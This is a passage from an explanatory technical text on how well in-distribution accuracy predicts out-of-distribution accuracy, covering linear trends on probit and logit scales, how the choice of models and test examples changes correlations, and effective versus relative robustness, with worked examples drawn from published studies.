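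An example with three models shows how this produces a line. Suppose their ID accuracies are 40%, 60% and 80%, and each model correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. The middle model then gets a further 20% of the test set right, and the best model another 20% beyond that. Suppose also that the shift changes the frequency of each of these two groups of images by at most a fifth, so that each makes up between 16% and 24% of the new test set. If the weakest and strongest models score 30% and 70% on the new test set, the two groups together still make up 40% of it. The middle model scores 30% plus the share of the first group, which is between 46% and 54% and so within four points of the line through the other two models.

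This argument depends on overlap between the models' correct answers. Mania and Sra construct three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% whose mistakes are independent. Under a shift no larger than the one they measured between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the middle model can end up 16.3 points from the line through the other two. If the models' correct answers were nested, the limit would be 5.5 points.

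They calculate that for more realistic models, whose correct answers are only approximately nested, some line must pass within 4.2 points of all three. Real ImageNet models lie within one point of the probit line, so the argument explains why the trend is roughly linear but not why the fit is so close. The guarantee is weaker for CIFAR-10.1, where some rare groups of images become more than twice as common, even though the observed fit is just as tight. The argument also does not explain why different models make similar mistakes.

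Mania and Sra found that a two-piece line on ordinary axes fits the 66 ImageNet models about as well as a single straight line on probit axes (R² of 0.997 versus 0.998). The two pieces meet at the sixth least accurate model. The two-piece line has more adjustable parameters, so its good fit is less surprising. Even so, the comparison shows that a high R² on the probit scale does not prove that the data follow the Gaussian model.

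### High correlation with low retention

Because a correlation ignores the size of the loss, it can be perfect even when retention is low. Suppose that every model keeps exactly half of its ID accuracy:

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| B | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| C | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| D | 90% | 45% | 50% |

The Pearson correlation is exactly 1 on ordinary axes and 0.99 on probit axes. ID accuracy therefore predicts OOD accuracy almost perfectly, even though every model fails on more than half of the OOD examples. Models can also retain most of their accuracy when ID and OOD accuracy are uncorrelated. For example, four models with ID accuracies of 90%, 91%, 92% and 93% and OOD accuracies of 89%, 88%, 88% and 89% each retain more than 95% of their ID accuracy, but the correlation is zero.

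Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found that paraphrasing benchmark questions lowered models' scores but left their rankings stable. They had a language model write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and tested 34 language models on them. They compared the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so at least about 95% of pairs kept their order.

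Most models still scored lower on the paraphrases. Lunardi and colleagues made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one of the available wordings of each question at random. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did better on the original wording than on at least three quarters of these versions. Average accuracy over all models and benchmarks was about 59% on the original questions and 54% on the first paraphrase, so the models retained about 92% of their accuracy on average if the two figures cover comparable questions.

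The high τ does not explain why scores fell. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that models may have memorised the wording of older benchmarks. Alternatively, some paraphrases may have made the questions less clear, which could lower every model's score without changing the order. In *OODBench* (2026), ten leading vision-language models, which answer questions about images, all scored much lower on hard OOD examples than on ID ones. A fall shared by every model shows that the new examples are harder for all of them, but does not by itself show whether the ranking held.

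### Tests on language models

ID accuracy is harder to define for a large language model, because its training data cover much of the public internet and developers often don't publish them. One solution is to fine-tune several models on a known dataset and treat that dataset as in-distribution. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) did this with models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. Scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, predicted scores on similar questions about other kinds of text, such as Amazon reviews. Models pretrained on different text collections followed the same line.

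The study also estimated the line without OOD labels, using the share of examples on which two models give the same answer, called their agreement. When accuracies follow a line on the probit scale, agreements between pairs of models often follow one with almost the same slope and intercept. Researchers can therefore fit the line to agreements on unlabelled data and apply it to each model's ID accuracy to estimate its OOD accuracy. The method works only if the models differ enough. It was tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 images with classifiers trained on the frozen features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The method's average relative error was 14.6% when each classifier started from different random weights, and 37.0% when the classifiers differed only in the order of their training examples.

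ID and OOD accuracy can be strongly correlated on one OOD test but not on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned seven OPT and OLMo2 models on 128 examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Calculated from their published averages, the Pearson correlation between accuracy on SNLI and accuracy on MNLI, a similar dataset, is 0.96. The correlation is only 0.03 between SNLI and PAWS, a dataset of sentence pairs that share most of their words. The four OPT models all score close to the 50% chance level on PAWS, so differences in their SNLI accuracy do not predict their PAWS accuracy.

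Boglioni and colleagues also followed each model during fine-tuning and removed the part of its OOD accuracy that its ID accuracy predicted. The remaining variation on one OOD test correlated positively with that on another for some models and negatively for others. A model that does better on one OOD test than its ID accuracy predicts may therefore do worse than predicted on another.

For models that nobody has fine-tuned, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, replaced accuracy with loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct text. Across more than 6,000 checkpoints, they found that the losses on two datasets, L_x and L_y, approximately follow a shifted power law:

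L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

E_x and E_y are the lowest losses achievable on each dataset with the given training data, and K and κ are fitted constants. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope κ:

ln(L_y − E_y) ≈ κ ln(L_x − E_x) + ln K

Logarithms of the excess loss therefore serve the same purpose here as probits do for accuracy. The relationship held even on a science test where one model never rose above chance accuracy, because the probabilities it assigned to the right answers improved before its choices did. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, while changing the architecture or the model's size had little effect. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' standard models had about 420 million parameters, but they also trained other sizes and included published models.

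Other studies use an established benchmark as the reference. Neither benchmark represents the training data, so these comparisons measure whether a model ranking carries over from one benchmark to the other. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared 29 models on tests written in a particular language and on a translation of MMLU into that language. Kendall's τ was between 0.87 and 0.89 for three of the native tests, and the same five models came top on both versions. For a test of facts about Sweden, τ was only 0.51. The paper warns that a high τ may arise only because strong models do well on most tests, so it doesn't prove that the translated test measures the same knowledge as the native one.

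The correlation also depends on what each point represents. *YourBench* (2025) generated new, harder questions for seven MMLU subjects and tested eight models. The Pearson correlation between old and new scores was 0.96 when each point was a model's average over the subjects, and the models ranked in the same order, but the correlation fell to 0.38 when each point was one model's score in one subject. Averaging removes noise in the individual scores, but it also removes differences in how much harder each subject became. The 0.96 correlation is therefore good evidence that the old scores can identify the best model overall, but much weaker evidence that they can predict a model's score in one subject.

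### Choosing a model by ID accuracy

In practice, a strong correlation across models is mainly useful for choosing between them. Miller and colleagues point out that if a line with a positive slope fits closely, the model with the best ID accuracy should also be the best, or close to it, after the shift. Around 80% accuracy on ImageNet, the line through the three example models predicts that a two-point lead becomes a lead of about 2.4 points on ImageNetV2. If both models lie within one point of the line, a two-point lead is large enough to keep the same model ahead on ImageNetV2, but a half-point lead could easily be reversed.

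Predicting OOD accuracy from ID accuracy requires evidence that the line relating them holds for similar models and a similar shift. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), language models typically moved six or seven places between the rankings on commonsense tests and on practical tasks, so the commonsense ranking was a poor guide to the practical one.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, found a similar problem in vision-language models that answer whether an object is present in an image. They ranked 18 models by errors on questions about random objects, and again by how often the models reported absent objects that the scene suggested, such as a remote control in a living room. The Spearman correlation between the rankings was −0.15, but with only 18 models, this is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.3. Only the first ranking counts errors on objects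 that are present, so the change of questions may not be the only reason the rankings disagree.

The study gives a simple reason why the best model can change with the share d of questions that are misleading in this way. A model's expected error is its error at d = 0 plus d times the extra error that misleading questions cause. Suppose model A's error is 10% + 60% × d and model B's is 15% + 20% × d. Model A is better at d = 0, and the two are equal at d = 0.125. At d = 0.5, A's error is 40% and B's is 25%, a reversal that a ranking made at d = 0 cannot show.

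Mohammad and Younis therefore judge a selection rule by its regret, the error of the chosen model minus the error of the best available one. On test sets where most questions were about objects suggested by the scene, choosing the model with the lowest error on POPE, a standard test for such mistakes, gave an average regret of 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the image collection. They also tested a rule that takes each model's ordinary error and adds its measured sensitivity to misleading scenes multiplied by the estimated share of misleading questions. On new images from two collections, the model chosen by this rule had an error of 18.8%, compared with 30.4% for the model chosen by ordinary error alone. On a third collection, COCO, the rule did not lower the error, although they had predicted that it would.

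## How the choice of models and test examples changes the correlation

Studies of the same distribution shift can disagree about whether ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy. For tumour slides from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found an R² of only 0.40. Wenzel and colleagues found no trend, because their networks had similar ID accuracies but very different OOD accuracies. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found groups of classifiers whose accuracy at the new hospital fell as their ID accuracy rose. The three studies used different sets of models. Changing the test images can also reverse a correlation.

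### A narrow range of accuracies

A correlation tends to be weaker when all the models have similar ID accuracies. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Here are eight invented models:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy (%) | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 93 |
| OOD accuracy (%) | 33 | 37 | 47 | 63 | 73 | 68 | 69 | 76 |

Every model lies three points above or below the line on which OOD accuracy is ID accuracy minus 20. The Pearson correlation is 0.98 for all eight models but 0.35 for the best four. If the scatter around a rising line is unrelated to ID accuracy, then

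r = b·s_x / √(b²·s_x² + s_e²)

where b is the slope of the line, s_x is the standard deviation of the ID accuracies and s_e is the standard deviation of the distances from the line. In the example, b is 1 and s_e is 3 for both groups, but s_x falls from 15.5 to 1.1.

The correlation of 0.35 means that ID accuracy is a poor guide to choosing among models E to H, but it doesn't refute the wider trend. Similarly, adding very weak models to a study can raise the correlation without making ID accuracy more useful for choosing among the strong ones.

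### Pooling families of models

Combining two families of models can hide a trend that exists in both. The results that Boglioni and colleagues published for models fine-tuned on MNLI give an example:

| Model | MNLI (ID) | PAWS (OOD) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 81.6% | 46.3% |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.7% | 47.3% |
| OPT 13B | 87.3% | 48.5% |
| OPT 30B | 89.0% | 48.6% |
| OLMo2 7B | 75.1% | 59.1% |
| OLMo2 13B | 61.2% | 54.7% |
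| OLMo2 32B | 87.4% | 66.9% |

The correlation is 0.98 within each family but −0.15 over all seven models, because the OLMo2 models are on average less accurate on MNLI and more accurate on PAWS than the OPT models. This example shows how pooling families can change a correlation, but it is weaker evidence about the families themselves, because each has only three or four models and the OPT models are again close to chance on PAWS.

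Pooling model families can also create a positive trend. Suppose one family has a model with 70% ID and 60% OOD accuracy and another with 72% and 58%, while a second family has a model with 90% and 80% and another with 92% and 78%. Within each family, the model with higher ID accuracy has lower OOD accuracy, yet the correlation across all four models is 0.98.

*LCA-on-the-Line* (2024) reports a larger case with real models, pooling ordinary image classifiers with vision-language models, which can have lower ImageNet accuracy but generalise better. In this pool, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A drops to 0, although ImageNet accuracy still predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy well. The paper proposes another ID measure, based on how far a model's predicted classes are from the correct ones in a class hierarchy. This measure has a correlation above 0.7 with ImageNet-A accuracy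 in the same pool.

Someone choosing between models from both families needs the pooled correlation. The correlation within a family is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether improving one kind of model's ID performance is likely to improve its OOD performance.

### Classifiers that trade ID for OOD accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues saw no trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy among more than 31,000 networks with nine architectures. Teney and colleagues suspected that such surveys had missed trade-offs because their models were too alike. They tested this on the tumour slides with ten copies of DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, that differed only in the random seed used for their original training. They retrained only the last layer of each network, a linear classifier, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data (epochs), which gave 1,000 classifiers.

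They also used a method that trains 24 classifiers at once on the same frozen features and penalises them for relying on the same ones. Its loss is

L = L_classification + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of classifiers and all training images. The gradient ∇gᵢ measures how classifier i's highest class score responds to small changes in each feature. The product for a pair is large when both classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, so minimising the loss pushes them to use different ones. Repeating this for every combination of network, seed and training length gave another 24,000 classifiers.

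Teney and colleagues plotted each of the ten original networks separately. Among the ordinary classifiers, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and reduce OOD accuracy. This pattern appeared for nearly all ten networks, but sometimes only on enlarged plots because the ID accuracies were so close together. It was much clearer with the more varied classifiers. In several plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, so the classifier with the best ID accuracy was not the best at the new hospital.

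To show how earlier work could have missed this, they kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one plot. The points formed a nearly vertical band, like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found. Fixing the training length had restricted the range, and pooling the networks had added large differences in OOD accuracy unrelated to training length. Wenzel and colleagues had also limited their main experiments to four combinations of learning rate and training length, chosen to include the best-performing models.

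Choosing models by ID accuracy before measuring the correlation has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues criticise a study that tuned every method for ID performance on the Spawrious benchmark and then found no correlation between ID and OOD performance. All the methods had reached 98–99% ID accuracy, which left almost no variation in ID accuracy to correlate with OOD performance.

They found inverse patterns in four of five further datasets, using standard training methods and a point for every epoch:

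- A small language model sorted abstracts of research papers into 172 subjects. There was a clear trade-off between accuracy on papers from the training period and on papers from another period.
- Image classifiers identified birds whose usual backgrounds were swapped between training and testing. ID accuracy and accuracy on the worst-served group moved in opposite directions.
- Language models identified toxic comments. The trade-off was pronounced when the whole model was fine-tuned and minimal when only a linear classifier was trained.
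- Networks classified yearbook portraits from different periods. The correlation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.

In the fifth dataset, hospital records used to predict readmission, ID and OOD performance mostly rose together. The bird and comment results are weaker evidence about new data than the others. Their "OOD accuracy" is accuracy on the group where the model is least accurate, which can conflict with average accuracy even without a new source of data.

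These experiments show that inverse patterns occur with real data, but not how common the patterns are, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. They deliberately looked for variety, so their models don't represent those that people normally deploy. Still, early stopping is an ordinary training choice, and a developer who always keeps the epoch with the highest ID accuracy would miss the models that do better after the shift.

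### Selecting the test examples

ID and OOD accuracy can be positively correlated over a whole test set but negatively correlated on some of its images. Suppose that three models with ID accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% classify 100 OOD images. They get 40, 56 and 72 of the 80 daylight images right, and 12, 8 and 4 of the 20 night images. Their overall OOD accuracies are 52%, 64% and 76%, which have a correlation of 1 with ID accuracy, while their accuracies on the night images have a correlation of −1 with it.

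Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models and measure their ID accuracy.
2. Record whether each model classifies each OOD example correctly.
3. Choose the number of examples to select, S.
4. Give each example a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

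r(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)²

Here r is the Pearson correlation on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and most weights end up near 0 or 1, which identifies the selected examples.

Terra Incognita is a set of camera-trap photographs of animals. Models were trained on images from three locations and tested on 6,122 images from a fourth. The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance was 0.89 over all the test images, but −0.77 over a selected 1,000 of them (about 16%). The selection included images such as infrared photographs and partly hidden bobcats, and left out images such as bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

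A search through thousands of images could find a negative correlation by chance. Which models get an image right is partly random, so the search could collect images on which the better models happened to fail. To test for this, Salaudeen and colleagues divided the models at random, using 60% to select images, 20% to tune the procedure and 20% to measure the final correlation. If the negative correlation came only from chance failures in the first group, it should have disappeared in the last.

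Randomly dividing the networks between selection and final measurement is not a complete safeguard, because related networks may share accidental mistakes. Another test assigned each architecture family entirely to one use or the other. For the chest X-rays, the example the paper presents in detail, the correlation was then weaker but still negative.

In other controls, a random 1,000 images from Terra Incognita kept the correlation at 0.89, while the 1,000 that models misclassified most often gave −0.24, so difficulty alone does not explain the correlation of −0.77. When nearly every model fails on the same images, accuracy barely varies and can't correlate strongly with anything. Choosing the images least similar to the training data usually gave a positive correlation. Subsets of different sizes also overlapped more than random ones would, although they all came from the same images and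 models.

These controls make a chance result unlikely, at least where the negative correlation is strong. They do not show that the pattern would recur in new photographs, because the images were not divided into selection and test groups. A stronger test would identify a visible property that the selected images share, such as infrared lighting, and check whether models with lower ID accuracy also do better on new images with that property.

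The cause of the negative correlations is also uncertain. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute them to features that help on ID data but mislead on some OOD examples. Wrong labels could have a similar effect. In a two-class task, a model is scored as correct on a mislabelled image only if it misclassifies the image, which better models do less often. The hardest-images control does not rule this out, because it tends to select images that almost all models get wrong rather than images on which weak and strong models differ.

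The next table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower, among the sizes the paper lists. It also gives Spearman's correlation, which is less sensitive to a few unusual models.

| OOD data | Pearson, all examples | Share selected | Pearson, selected | Spearman, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
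| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs of five object types | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of seven object types | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions are the same with Spearman's correlation. This is true for the chest X-rays and toxic comments. For hospital 5 and the sketches, however, Spearman's correlation is positive, and a minority of models may be responsible for the negative Pearson correlation. For the 1,000 Terra Incognita images, Spearman's correlation is −0.22 with a standard error of 0.18, which is weak evidence that the ranking reverses.

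The chest X-rays are the most striking case because the selected images make up most of the test set. About 39% of the selected images show no abnormality, compared with 38% of all images, so a change in the mix of labels does not explain the reversal. One group of lung-lining conditions was more common among the selected images, at 68% compared with 61%.

Changing the models can turn the correlation positive again on the same selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models without training them on these datasets. The models' ID accuracy correlated with their accuracy on the selected images at 0.84 for Terra Incognita and 0.94 for the chest X-rays. This doesn't prove that the models are robust, because the ID images and the selected images may both be new to them, or both may have been in their training data.

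### Memorised label noise

The training data can also reverse the correlation. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when a model memorises wrong labels. The features that determine the true class can't predict a wrong label, so to fit it the model has to use nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task but happen to distinguish that example from others.

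Small weights on many nuisance features can do little harm until the data shift. Suppose that the useful features contribute 1 to an example's score in a linear classifier, which is correct whenever the total score is positive. The classifier also puts a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 on each of k nuisance features, which vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. Their contributions mostly cancel out, and their sum has a standard deviation of 0.03√k. If a shift then moves every nuisance feature by 0.25 in the direction that lowers the score, the changes add up and the score falls by 0.025k.

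| Nuisance features used | Random variation in the score | Average score, ID | Average score, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 0.23 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Both classifiers are almost always right on ID data. After the shift, the first is still almost always right, but the second is wrong about 98% of the time.

When some training labels are wrong, adding more training data can raise ID accuracy while lowering OOD accuracy. If 20% of labels are wrong, 300 examples contain about 60 errors to memorise and 3,000 contain about 600. Sanyal and colleagues simulated a task with one useful feature and 299 nuisance features. As the training set grew, the classifiers learned the useful feature better, which raised ID accuracy, but they also put more weight on the nuisance features, which lowered OOD accuracy. Without wrong labels, more data raised both accuracies.

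The simulated shift was a severe test because it moved the nuisance features against each trained classifier's weights. Miller and colleagues had instead assumed a shift whose direction is independent of the weights when they derived the straight line. As Sanyal and colleagues made the shift less directly opposed to the weights, the correlation gradually became positive again.

They also tested the idea on satellite images of five kinds of site. In 90% of the training images, each kind of site was paired with a fixed region of the world, which gave the networks a misleading shortcut. They then added label noise with probability 0.5 and trained more than 400 networks. ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated only when the training data contained the shortcut and the networks had memorised all the noisy labels. Without label noise, the correlation was positive. It was also positive, though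 weaker, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller network prevented full memorisation. With noisy labels but no link between region and label, it was close to zero.

Most datasets probably have noise in far fewer than half of their labels, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it matters. The experiment still limits what we can infer from Miller and colleagues' finding that more data moved CIFAR-10 models up the same line. Teney and colleagues add that collecting more data in the same way does not remove a misleading association, such as an animal usually appearing against one background, because the new examples contain it too.

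### Averaging correlations across datasets

Wenzel and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation between ID and OOD error for each of their 172 pairs of datasets and then averaged the results, giving each of their ten tasks equal weight. A high average would mean that ID accuracy usually ranks models well within a pair, but the models from different pairs could still lie on different lines:

| Dataset pair | ID accuracies | OOD accuracies | Correlation |
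|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, mild shift | 50%, 55%, 60% | 45%, 50%, 55% | 1 |
| Easy task, severe shift | 85%, 90%, 95% | 20%, 25%, 30% | 1 |
| All six results pooled | – | – | −0.86 |

The average of the two correlations is 1, yet a single line fitted to all six points would slope downwards. A model with 90% ID accuracy has 25% OOD accuracy on the second pair, a figure you could not predict from the average correlation. Pooling would also produce a misleading upward trend if some datasets were easy both before and after the shift and others were hard both times, even if ID accuracy predicted nothing within any pair. Wenzel and colleagues avoided pooling for this reason.

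Their actual average was about 0.49, and their plots suggest that this reflects a mixture of strong and weak correlations rather than a moderate correlation everywhere. ID and OOD accuracy were clearly related in nearly all pairs from two collections of drawings and photographs. In simulated images of car interiors, networks with almost the same ID accuracy usually had very different OOD accuracies. On Terra Incognita, where they trained on one location at a time, OOD accuracy was either uniformly low or unrelated to ID accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues' correlation of 0.89 came from models trained on three locations together.

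The average is therefore a weak basis for assuming that ID accuracy will identify the best model on a new shift. Wenzel and colleagues found that, when several shifted datasets are available for the same task, a model's average accuracy on all but one of them predicted its accuracy on the remaining one more reliably than ID accuracy did.

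## Effective robustness: OOD accuracy above a fitted trend

When models follow a common trend, retention usually rises with ID accuracy, so a more accurate model can look more robust without departing from the trend at all. Suppose that three models lie exactly on the line

logit(OOD accuracy) = logit(ID accuracy) − 1

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Points lost | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35.6% | 24.4 | 59% |
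| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 | 74% |
| 90% | 76.8% | 13.2 | 85% |

The shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor, about 0.37, yet the best model retains 26 percentage points more than the weakest. Comparing accuracy drops in logits would remove this difference, but only because the line here has a slope of 1. Real trend lines have other slopes, so researchers must estimate the trend before they can tell whether a model departs from it.

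### Measuring the distance from the trend

Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_in and acc_out are its ID and OOD accuracy, and β(x) is the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. To find β, they took 78 standard models, which had learned only from the usual ImageNet training set and without any method meant to improve robustness. They converted both accuracies of each model to logits and fitted a straight line with slope a and intercept b. Converting the line back to accuracies gives

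β(x) = expit(a × logit(x) + b)

where expit is the inverse of the logit. The line is straight on the logit scale, but effective robustness is in percentage points.

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 for the linear trend that predicts ImageNetV2 accuracy from ImageNet accuracy, both in logits. ResNet-152 has an ImageNet accuracy of 78.3%, which is a logit of 1.283. Its predicted logit on ImageNetV2 is 0.694, which is an accuracy of 66.7%. The network scored 67.0%, so its effective robustness is 0.3 points.

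| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Predicted | Retention | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.8% | 77.9% | +0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 85.6% | +0.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.4% | 87.1% | −0.2 |

PNASNet retains nine percentage points more of its accuracy than AlexNet, but both have close to the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts. The agreement is close partly because Andreassen and colleagues fitted the line to results that include these three models.

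A model with an effective robustness of zero can still lose accuracy under the shift, because zero means that it loses about as much as the reference models would at the same ID accuracy.

Few of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested were far above the ImageNetV2 line. Among the more accurate models, the main exceptions were trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points. EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on 300 million additional images, had an effective robustness of 1.1 points because it lost 7.5 points under the shift instead of the predicted 8.6. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.23 points below the line. Gains of about one point are weak evidence, since GoogLeNet, an older network with no special robustness training, was 1.0 point above the line, and sampling error on ImageNetV2's 10,000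 images is almost as large.

### Relative robustness

A model can rise above the line by becoming worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes. If f is the original model and f′ is the model after the intervention,

τ(f′) = acc_out(f′) − acc_out(f)

Here are three invented interventions on a model from the first table.

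| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 59.5% | 0 | – |
| With intervention P | 60% | 45.0% | +9.4 | −14.5 |
| With intervention Q | 90% | 76.8% | 0 | +17.3 |
| With intervention R | 80% | 65.0% | +5.5 | +5.5 |

P has the highest effective robustness, but no user would want it, because the original model is more accurate on both ID and OOD data. Q raises OOD accuracy the most, but by exactly as much as its ID gain predicts, so its effective robustness is zero. Taori and colleagues require a useful robustness intervention to have both effective and relative robustness above zero, and only R does.

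Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to fool it, shows why both effective and relative robustness are needed. ImageNet-Vid-Robust is a set of short sequences of video frames. ID accuracy is accuracy on one frame from each sequence. For OOD accuracy, a sequence counts as correct only if the model classifies that frame and all its similar neighbours (up to 20) correctly. On this test, adversarially trained models averaged +6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness.

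Those two averages cover different sets of models. The 6.7 covers all the adversarially trained models, while the −8.5 covers only variants of ResNet-50, which share a starting network. Average effective robustness for the ResNet-50 variants was +4.3. The two measures are linked by

τ(f′) = [ρ(f′) − ρ(f)] + [β(acc_in(f′)) − β(acc_in(f))]

The first bracket is the change in distance from the line, and the second is the change in OOD accuracy that the line predicts from the change in ID accuracy. If the original ResNet-50 was on the line, then for adversarial training the first bracket is +4.3 points and the second is about −12.8 points.

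Adversarial training did better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. One adversarially trained network, which also had layers for removing noise from its features, scored +22.7 on effective robustness and +5.7 on relative robustness. The measured benefit of a training method can therefore differ between shifts.

*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) applies the same two-part test and reports a more extreme conflict. Singh and colleagues used CLIP, which matches images with text, to identify animals in camera-trap photographs without training it on any of them. Its accuracy was 9.7% on the familiar cameras and 16.8% on new ones. The trend predicts only about 8.4% on new cameras for a model this weak on the familiar ones, so CLIP's effective robustness was +8.5. Its relative robustness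 was −23.2, because the study's baseline network reached about 40% on the new cameras after training on the full dataset.

That network is a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, not an earlier version of CLIP, so the −23.2 combines differences in pretraining with the effect of training on the animal photographs. Relative robustness needs no fitted line, but it still depends on the choice of baseline model.

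### Reference models, range and scale

A model's effective robustness depends on which reference models the trend is fitted to. Suppose that, at 80% ID accuracy, standard models score 60% on the OOD test and a more robust group scores 70%. A line fitted to the standard models gives the robust group an effective robustness of +10 points. A line fitted to equal numbers of both would pass near 65%, so the standard models would score −5 and the robust ones +5. Taori and colleagues avoid this by fitting the line only to standard models. Singh and colleagues have a further reason to leave CLIP out of their reference set, since no one can say which test data are in-distribution for it.

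The line also has to fit well. On the tumour slides, Singh and colleagues found an R² of only 0.50 and an average error of 3.4 points, so they prioritise relative robustness there. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks raised accuracy at the new hospital by 11.7 points but gave an effective robustness of −0.35. The −0.35 is well within the line's average error, so it is poor evidence that averaging added nothing beyond the trend.

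A straight line can fit poorly over part of the range even when the overall correlation is high. On ImageNet-A, the trend bends sharply at the accuracy of the ResNet-50 used to select the images, so Taori and colleagues fit two lines that meet there. For the four invented models used earlier to imitate this pattern, a single line on ordinary axes would give the best model an effective robustness of +12.8 and the next best −16.9, although the bend could account for both values.

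The choice of scale matters most near the ends of the accuracy range. Andreassen and colleagues obtained similar R² values for ImageNetV2 with ordinary accuracies (0.984), probits (0.995) and logits (0.996), but the lines diverge for very accurate models. For a model with 95% accuracy on ImageNet, a straight line through AlexNet and PNASNet predicts 85.1% on ImageNetV2 if drawn on ordinary axes and 90.3% if drawn on logit axes. If it scored 88%, the model would be 2.9 points above the first prediction and 2.3 points below the second, and neither sign would mean much without reference models of similar accuracy.

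### Models trained on different data

Effective robustness assumes that one test set measures ID accuracy for every model. That assumption fails for CLIP and similar models, which learn from images and captions collected from the web. They can classify ImageNet photographs zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's labels, by comparing each image with short descriptions of the classes. Several earlier studies used ImageNet as the ID test set and found very high effective robustness for such models.

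*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the choice of ID test can change which models appear more robust. It compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned images from the YFCC collection, using ImageNetV2 as the OOD test. The YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models when OOD accuracy was plotted against ImageNet accuracy, but mostly below them when it was plotted against accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

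Each group looked more robust on the plot where the "ID" test was unlike the group's own training data. A model tends to score lower on such a test, so the line predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model can easily exceed.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ID accuracies, x and y, one for each training dataset:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b)

The weights w_x and w_y and the constant b come from a least-squares fit, which produces a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is again actual OOD accuracy minus the prediction:

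ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f))

To make a labelled test set from captioned images, they automatically matched the captions with ImageNet's class names. They also trained models on parts of each dataset and on mixtures of the two, so that the fit would cover many combinations of x and y. The next table gives average effective robustness in percentage points. They used 15 million images from LAION, another collection of captioned web images.

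| Models | Compared with | One ID test set | Two ID test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
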